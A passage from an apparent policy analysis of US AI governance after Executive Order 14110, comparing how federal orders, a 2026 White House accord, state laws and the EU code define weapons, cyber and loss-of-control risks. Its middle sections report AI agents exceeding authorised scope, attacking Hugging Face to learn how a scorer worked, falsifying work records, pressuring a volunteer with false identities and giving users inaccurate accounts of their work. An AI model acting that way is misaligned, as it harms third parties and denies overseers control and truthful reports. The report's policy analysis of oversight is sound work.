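
| Section | Subject | Coverage of evasion of control |
|---|---|---|
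| 4.1(a) | NIST's testing guidelines and benchmarks | Possible, but the only examples are cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 4.1(b) | Energy's tools for testing model outputs | Not among the six kinds of threat |
| 4.2(a)–(b) | Reports from developers | Indirect, through self-replication and tool use |
| 4.2(c)–(d) | Foreign customers of cloud companies | None; the concern is malicious customers |
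| 4.3(a) | AI in critical infrastructure | Only where a failure of the AI disrupts a service |
| 4.3(b) | AI for finding and repairing software flaws | None |
| 4.4 | CBRN misuse and synthetic DNA | None |
| 4.5 | Labelling of AI-made content | None |
| 4.6 | Open-weight models | Not named, though the question about risks was open-ended |
| 4.7 | Security reviews of federal data | None; the concerns are CBRN weapons and autonomous cyber attacks |
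| 4.8 | A national security memorandum | Not named |

NIST had the most room to address evasion of human control, since its guidelines were supposed to help developers red-team dual-use foundation models in general. A separate report on evasion could at least have defined the phrase, though a defender of the order could say that the guidelines were enough for 2023, when there was little evasion to study. Homeland Security's weapons office also wrote its report early, when its leader thought AI had not yet made weapons easier to create, and it still worked out where officials might intervene.

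Self-replication, on the interim test list, was the nearest substitute in the order itself, though a model can copy itself without deceiving anyone.

### From "system autonomy" to silence

Biden came closer to addressing evasion of human control in his October 2024 memorandum. He acknowledged that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" and included "system autonomy" among the risks the AI Safety Institute should assess. The institute's first tests were to cover whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities.

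Autonomy is an imperfect substitute for evasion. An agent that works alone for a day and reports honestly on what it did is autonomous but still under control. A chatbot can also mislead its user without acting on its own. The word "malicious" fits poorly in cases like the accounting agent, which acted only to finish its task.

Biden also told the institute to write guidance for developers, including on how to measure biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and prevent "malicious or improper use". The listed topics were not exhaustive, but they did not include autonomy. The institute had to test for autonomous behaviour itself, but had no specific instruction to show developers how. Several agencies also had to prioritise safety research, which could include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That work might help expose deception, but Biden did not ask for a report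 on it.

When the institute became CAISI in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are the first three risks in Biden's list for the institute, in the same order. The fourth was system autonomy, which the department left out without giving a reason. The word "demonstrable" suggests that officials considered it too speculative, though "such as" left CAISI free to study it.

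The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. The concern is that foreign developers or spies could plant hidden functions in a model, so a person would still be responsible for the harm.

The subject returned to federal policy through incident response, the procedures an organisation follows after a computer failure or attack. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST add AI to existing procedures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST held a workshop on this in May 2026, and a serious AI incident occurred within two months.

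### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant each agent to work alone, but many communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to share models and data.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication and about 700 joined the attack. An unintended fault in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and these agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They joined in even though they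 recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues found falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it small in scale.

The researchers' account of the motive is plausible but provisional. They spent six days at OpenAI and gave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

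In a related incident that month, agents in a UK AI Security Institute cyber evaluation took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often commercial products would take such actions.

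In September an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training run that was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company then paused similar work with its most capable models.

Days later, on 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

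One possible cause is that developers want agents to persist. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at avoiding "model laziness", or giving up before a task is complete, and that Jain described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits. OpenAI also calls one of the models in the July test, an internal one, "highly-persistent". This is suggestive, but OpenAI was still planning to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse.

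Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra varied with the setting. OpenAI's safety overview describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But in the UK institute's simulated cyber tests, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes judged an action to be out of scope and went ahead anyway.

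Both findings can be true, because a model may respect limits more often in ordinary programming than in a hacking exercise, especially with its usual safeguards off, as they were in the British tests. Awareness of the simulation may also have affected the model's behaviour. A single score for "evasion of control" would hide these differences.

### Was it "deception or obfuscation"?

| Incident | Outside the authorised task? | Who or what did the agents deceive? |
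|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July | Yes | Mainly an automated scorer, or so they intended |
| British evaluation, July | Yes, in 10 of 122 runs | An outside volunteer, in at least one case |
| OpenAI training run, September | Yes | No deception reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, internal tests | Yes | Users, through inaccurate accounts of its work |

In all four cases, AI acted outside its authorised task. At least three involved deception, but only GPT-6.1 Astra clearly misled the people it was working for, and public accounts don't explain how OpenAI distinguished deception from error. In July the agents were acting to get a better score, and nothing in the findings on motive suggests that they were trying to escape human control. Still, a record falsified for a scorer also misleads anyone who reads it later, so the order's wording is relevant to these events, though too narrow for them.

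*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, gives a closer description. It defines a "control incident" as "significant uninstructed actions" by AI agents that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures the operator uses to ensure human oversight. The definition doesn't require deception, and the Hugging Face attack fits it whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

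"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a hacker tricks an agent into stealing a file, that is an ordinary security incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. The agencies thus separated evasion of human control from misuse by its cause, which the 2023 definition had not done. However, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may combine misuse, malfunction and unintended actions in one part of its general guidance, alongside the separate document on agents.

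The new definition can't replace the old clause, because it describes an event, while section 3(k) describes an ability. Officials need a description of the ability to decide which models to examine before anything goes wrong. A model that successfully deceived its overseers might also leave no incident to record, and the order's wording still fairly describes that worst case. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that methods for detecting loss of control have fallen behind what the models can do.

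Some analysts hold the developers more responsible. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, calls the incidents "containment failures" and blames the companies' security practices as well as weak regulation. This usefully corrects talk of rogue machines, since OpenAI chose the tests and built the environments. But better containment would not have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports to its users.

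Congress took up the subject on 30 September 2026, when METR's president testified at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had published his letter to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI, the agency best placed to study the subject, to stop publishing its test findings. By November the centre, now renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House told the AP that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, but did not specify which risks it would cover.

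## Federal policy after the revocation, 2025 to 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. Executive Order 14148, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists it 59th among the 78 actions he cancelled. He justified the cancellations by objecting to diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and excessive regulation, and gave no reason specific to AI.

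From that day, agencies no longer had to carry out the order's remaining tasks. The revocation did not by itself withdraw reports already published under the order or end agreements with companies, which stay in force until they expire or one side ends them.

Trump therefore ordered two reviews. The heads of two White House policy councils had to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". The national security adviser had to examine every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend by 6 March 2025 which to cancel. The second review covered the October 2024 memorandum that divided AI testing among the agencies.

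Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump asked for another review, limited to actions taken under the 2023 order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his aim of American dominance in AI. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The order did not replace the 2023 order's list of dangers with a new one.

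In March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect. Biden had relied on that emergency as a legal basis for the cloud rule.

### What survived

The testing agreements survived because they didn't depend on the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute examine their models. In May 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate models before release, according to an anonymous blog post, *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

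On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the law firm Paul, Weiss describes as a memorandum on AI and national security. It is unclear whether NSPM-11 formally replaced Biden's memorandum, and which dangers, if any, it names.

| Instrument | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reporting duty | Ended as a standing instruction; the Defense Production Act still permits compulsory surveys | White House; BIS's proposed rule |
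| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Not final when Trump revoked the order; no final version apparent since | AGORA's entry on the rule |
| Proposed rule for cloud companies | No final version apparent; the 2021 order on identity checks and the emergency behind it remain | White House; its March 2026 notice |
| Published reports | Still available; their recommendations never had legal force | Defense One, on the Homeland Security report |
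| Testing agreements | Continued, with three more developers | *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* |
| DNA screening framework | Stayed in place until a new policy replaced it in November 2026 | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| October 2024 memorandum | Outlasted the revocation; its status since NSPM-11 is unclear | White House; Paul, Weiss |

The government stopped requiring companies to report planned training runs, but gained more chances to examine finished models. This may have been a fair exchange for learning about dangerous abilities, because the reporting rule never required anyone to run tests. The weakness of the new arrangement is that companies can refuse to have their models examined.

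### The same dangers in new wording

Federal policy was again addressing chemical, biological and cyber risks from AI within five months of the revocation. In June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he kept the centre's work on evaluating models and directed it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

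The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, 181 days after Trump asked for it. The plan warned that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyber attacks and the development of "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives (CBRNE) weapons".

| | Section 3(k), 2023 | CAISI statement, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
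| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | "biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Not named | Named, with explosives added |
| Cyber attack | Powerful, automated attacks through software flaws | "cybersecurity" | "cyberattacks" |
| Evasion of human control | Named | Not named; covert behaviour is a concern only in adversaries' AI | Not among the national security risks; control is a research topic |
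| Who misuses the model | Non-experts, for weapons | Nobody specified | Nobody specified, except "malicious actors" in the passage on pathogens |

Lutnick probably left out nuclear and radiological weapons because NNSA already led those tests. The word "demonstrable" is a larger change. Section 3(k) could cover a model that did not yet present a danger if someone could easily modify it to do so. An official who read Lutnick's wording strictly would wait for evidence that the danger was real.

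Neither document kept the idea of lowering a barrier for non-experts. Both are therefore more flexible than the weapons clause, since an evaluator can also ask whether a model helps a trained virologist. But they also lack the clause's only built-in comparison, so anyone measuring uplift under the Action Plan would have to decide whose performance to compare.

The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for these risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have the relevant expertise. CAISI would also look for hidden functions in foreign models. Control of AI, the order's third danger, came up in a separate passage, which recommended research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The White House treated it there as an engineering problem, and was mostly concerned that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict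 or explain.

The White House warned that AI could open new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens, and its main response was DNA screening. It wanted federally funded institutions to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it wanted this screening enforced rather than left to suppliers' assurances. The November 2026 policy largely did this. The plan also called for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, which would make it harder for a customer refused by one supplier to buy from another. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for biological risks.

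The White House did not credit the 2023 order for these parallels, and the resemblance is weak evidence of copying. By 2025, developers and governments routinely listed CBRN weapons and cyber attack together as AI risks, so the pairing could have come from many sources. The Action Plan was a list of recommendations and gave no model a legal status. Trump created such a status by executive order a little over ten months later.

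### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, changed the administration's approach. Anthropic released the model to only about 50 organisations in April 2026. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument between officials worried about such models and officials opposed to safety reviews that might slow the industry. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

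President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced it would expand access to Mythos to about 200 organisations. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government access to a model for 90 days, but the final text allows up to 30.

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates the category "covered frontier model". The process in section 3 works as follows:

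1. Agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
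5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it later. Trump set no minimum time between the two releases, so the partners could have months to prepare or no time at all.

| | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|
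| Danger | Weapons, cyber attack and evasion of control, as examples | Cyber capabilities only |
| Size and breadth | Tens of billions of parameters; broad data; many uses | No public condition |
| Threshold | Public but undefined: "high levels of performance" | Set by benchmarks, but classified |
| Who decides | Nobody named | The NSA's director |
| Consequence | Compulsory reports, triggered in practice by compute | Voluntary access before release |

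The new category avoids some of the old definition's faults. The order does not exclude a small model that is very good at hacking, and a developer that is unsure about its model can ask whether it is covered. But nobody outside the process can check the answer. Section 3(k) was vaguely worded, but readers could at least see which abilities and conditions mattered.

Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can ignore the whole process without violating the order.

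Most of the remaining provisions concern defence. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. A clearinghouse is useful when many organisations run the same model on the same programs, because they will tend to find the same flaws. CISA had to help infrastructure operators get AI tools, including covered models where appropriate, and Trump gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The Treasury had worried about small institutions like these in 2024. According to Biometric Update, the order leaves open whether they have the staff to run such tools safely.

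Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the approach as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

### What the agencies produced

The most concrete result was Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June. Civilian federal agencies must follow it, and they may no longer rely mainly on fixed severity scores when deciding which software flaws to address first. Biometric Update reports that CISA attributed the change partly to AI speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The directive improves the government's own defences but places no requirements on AI developers.

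The framework for covered models was due on Saturday 1 August. The following Monday, an official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a scheme for testing hacking capabilities, which matches the order. Stanciuc also notes that it came only weeks after rogue agents had breached companies.

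The White House did not publish its framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that by 10 September the White House had not said when it would, and that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose results or say who had taken part. The text was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders could not determine, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

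The best evidence that anyone used the framework is a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said in early September that the company had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". This does not establish that the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, because a company can enter the process to find out whether its model qualifies.

### How voluntary was it?

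Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, had been on sale for three days. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the controls to concern about technologies essential to national security and to a dispute over a "jailbreak" (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit.

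The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

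The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, and Adam Conner wrote both its article and the later Lawfare piece about open questions, so they are not independent assessments. But the account of the GPT-5.6 episode comes from OpenAI's own announcement, and the episode is strong evidence that officials can delay a release by asking. It is weaker evidence of a general licensing system, because one company complied soon after the government had acted against its main competitor, and nobody has shown that every developer now has to wait for permission.

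Section 3(c) leaves the dispute unresolved because it only prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for a licence. Export controls come from other law, which the order did not change, so the government could respect the ban on licensing and still use export controls to block a model.

Biden's 2023 order made reporting compulsory, but it was unclear what the government could do if a report was alarming. Trump made access voluntary, and his government later showed that it could take a model off the market. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It objects mainly to a president doing this in secret, when neither a court nor Congress can check the decision. It gives the example of an administration that secretly names one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an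 election and leaves out the other's.

According to RUSI, a weakness in the safeguards was also one reason for the government's action. The 2023 definition, in section 3(k), disregarded safeguards, so a jailbreak would not have affected whether a model qualified. The difference makes sense because the definition was meant to identify which models to examine, while officials making a decision about release have to consider what the public can actually get a model to do.

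### A secret test run by the NSA

There is a good reason for secrecy, since an adversary that knew which attacks the benchmarks included could work out which ones the American government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this point but argues that the order goes much further than this reason requires. Trump did not ask for an unclassified summary for Congress or give the government's auditors a role. Even people who build the models, or who defend power companies and banks, may never learn the threshold if they lack security clearances.

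Hickok is right that the government could publish more without revealing the tests. For example, it could announce how many models it had examined and how many had crossed the threshold. Neither number would help a hacker much. NNSA's list of indicators for Anthropic was a similar compromise.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's double role. The agency helps set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmarks consisted mostly of attacks on office computers, a model that was best at attacking industrial equipment would score low, and the people who chose the benchmarks would also judge whether that score was convincing.

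The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These outside organisations work under long-term government contracts, already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation admits that adding another assessor would take time and resources, and it would leave the final decision with the agencies. The proposal would be a limited improvement, because the centres it names rely on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and so would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

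It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Trump gave none, and early access to a powerful hacking model has commercial as well as defensive value. A bank that gets the model a month before its rivals can fix its systems first and perhaps advertise that fact to customers.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should define each agency's responsibilities by law and put CAISI in charge of evaluation. Under the order, NIST, which houses CAISI, is consulted only about the framework and is not among those the NSA's director consults before designating a model. CAISI has tested models since it was called AISI and has agreements with the main developers. However, it had stopped publishing research by November, so putting it in charge of evaluation would not by itself make the results public.

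### Biology, chemistry and autonomy

Section 3 of the order covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at finding software flaws would never become a covered frontier model, even if it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent or routinely deceived its operators. Section 3 does not direct anyone to test whether a model could help with biological weapons research. On the day that CBS News reported the framework was still hidden, Anthropic described scientists who had tried to use Claude for research that could have contributed to such weapons.

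The omission matters less in practice than the order's text suggests. The most capable chatbots tend to be good at many technical subjects, so a threshold based on hacking ability will probably cover most of the general models that people worry about in biology. The order also doesn't limit the government's 30 days to cyber tests, though a developer could insist on that limit in its confidentiality terms. CAISI's mission already included biology and chemistry, and NNSA had nuclear and radiological tests.

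Specialised biology models are the clearest gap. A protein design model such as ESM3 has no hacking ability, so it falls outside the new category, just as it fell outside section 3(k). The 2023 order did subject its developer to a separate compute threshold for biological data, but Trump's order has no equivalent.

There are still good reasons to start with cyber. Mythos had already shown cyber ability, which makes cyber misuse the most "demonstrable" of the dangers in Lutnick's sense. Cyber tests can also give fairly clear results, because an exploit either gets into the target system or doesn't. A plausible answer in a biological test doesn't show whether a person could carry it out in a laboratory.

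Early access is also more useful in computer security, where defenders can use the head start to repair their programs. In biology, a month's warning would let a developer strengthen its model's refusals and let officials alert DNA companies, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown pathogen in 30 days. This difference justifies putting cyber first in a scheme built on early access, but not omitting a biological threshold, since a designation could trigger stronger safeguards even where it gave defenders no head start.

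The order is least suited to risks from autonomous AI. In July, five weeks after Trump signed it, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Government access under the order begins shortly before a model goes to trusted partners, which may be too late to prevent such an incident. Section 4 doesn't cover it well either, because it is about prosecuting people who use AI to break into systems, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

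A cyber benchmark would show that such a model could break into a network, but not whether it was inclined to do so without instructions. To find that out, testers have to watch how the model behaves in many settings, and METR thought that fully investigating one incident could take weeks or months. Thirty days is reasonable for running automated benchmarks but short for this kind of testing. Adding autonomy to the order would therefore have required a different procedure, starting during development, which the administration was not prepared to impose.

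### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" was his chosen name for AI in general. The accord put unintended behaviour back into a White House text. Four of the six companies had also signed the first voluntary commitments in July 2023.

The signatories agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal that quotes the text at length. Lutnick listed the same three areas in the same order in June 2025, with "weapons" instead of "threats". The match is hard to explain by chance alone. The drafters may have worked from his statement, from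 Biden's 2024 memorandum, which used the same order, or from CAISI's description of its mission.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This covers the Hugging Face attack better than section 3(k) does, because it doesn't require deception. It is also narrower, because it doesn't cover the accounting agent that invents a payment without breaking into a system. Only the accord's more general promise to monitor "alignment" would apply to that agent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that promise as checking whether systems follow human intentions and values. The passage on monitoring does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

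Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Monitoring during training improves on Executive Order 14409, since several of that summer's incidents happened before release. But the accord contains no threshold for any of the dangers. A company can find that its model has become much better at biology, report this to its board and still comply. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness.

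Outside evaluators told NPR that their methods are not good enough to guarantee how a model will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to know how far a result applies outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results are less accurate for systems of several agents than for single models, because more things can vary. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that controls their access, and NPR found no uniform rules protecting them. The accord's third layer therefore depends heavily on how much access each company grants and on terms that the public may not see.

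The accord is voluntary, but it could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that promises like these can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless might ask why it had no outside auditor when its competitors did. The signatories wrote that turning the steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

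### Late 2026

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order does not change any duties or name any dangers, and for now both terms have the same legal meaning. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress can adopt. Arnold & Porter considers the proposal the part to watch because a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover.

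In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. In early December it met the AI companies to discuss how they would carry out the accord, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The board committees were to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether their companies had kept to the accord.

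## The categories in state law, the EU code and company policies

The September 2026 accord is voluntary, but the largest AI developers already had binding duties in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws that use most of its wording. All three laws name CBRN weapons, cyber attack and evasion of control, the dangers that section 3(k) of the 2023 order gave as examples. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, names them too.

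The state laws use these dangers differently from the order. Under section 3(k) of the order, whether a model counted as a dual-use foundation model depended partly on "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as any foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A developer can therefore tell from its own records whether the law applies, without deciding what counts as high performance. The dangers appear in a separate definition of "catastrophic risk", which large developers have to assess and manage.

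| | Section 3(k), 2023 | California, New York and Illinois | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts | Gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon | Significantly lowers barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increases the harm they can do |
| Cyber attack | Enables powerful attacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically | Carries out an attack without meaningful human oversight | Enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
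| Loss of control | Evades human control through deception or obfuscation | Evades the control of its developer or user | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Harm threshold | "Serious risk"; no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No figure; harm on a large scale |
| Compute threshold | None in 3(k); 10^26 for reports, or 10^23 for biology models | 10^26 | 10^25, from the EU's AI Act |
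| Legal force | No duty in 3(k) itself; compulsory reports under section 4.2 until the revocation | Binding, with civil penalties | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet binding duties in the AI Act |

### One definition in three states

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same words, though New York adopted them late. The bill its legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that they determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The threshold for critical harm was 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI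 Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), contains no ban on release. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original. But it also lowers the threshold for a catastrophe by adopting California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

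Illinois has the same penalties as New York. Both states require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies mandatory independent audits as the main addition in Illinois. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

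None of these laws forbids the release of a dangerous model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess their models and reduce the risks. They must follow it and publish a summary of the assessment for each new model. SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for these documents, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company could choose lenient thresholds and still comply. Even so, these requirements go further than the order, which never made companies run tests or publish the results.

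### "Expert-level assistance"

California's SB 53 replaced the executive order's wording about lowering the barrier for non-experts. It covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, a phrase that describes the quality of the help regardless of who receives it.

The committee's analysis shows that legislators still had beginners in mind. It explains that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could combine that information and guide the user through making a pathogen. A novice guided this way is getting expert-level help. However, the new wording leaves out a model whose help is modest but enough for a beginner to succeed. If a chatbot explained textbook steps and many more beginners succeeded as a result, it would match the weapons clause of 3(k), but a developer could argue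 that none of its help was expert-level.

SB 53 compares models with other sources of help only in an exclusion. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The working group that advised Newsom had recommended focusing on marginal risk, by comparing models with older technology such as search engines. Unlike NTIA's test, the exclusion does not compare a model with other foundation models, so a developer cannot dismiss a risk because a competitor's model gives the same information.

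### A model that helps only the chemist

If a large general model could work out why a trained chemist's attempts to make a nerve agent keep failing, a novice would still gain nothing from it because he would lack the skill to carry out the corrections.

The model meets the descriptive conditions in section 3(k) but does not match the weapons clause, because it does not lower the barrier for non-experts. It could still qualify under the definition's general wording if an official judged that helping trained chemists poses a serious risk to security or public health.

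Under SB 53:

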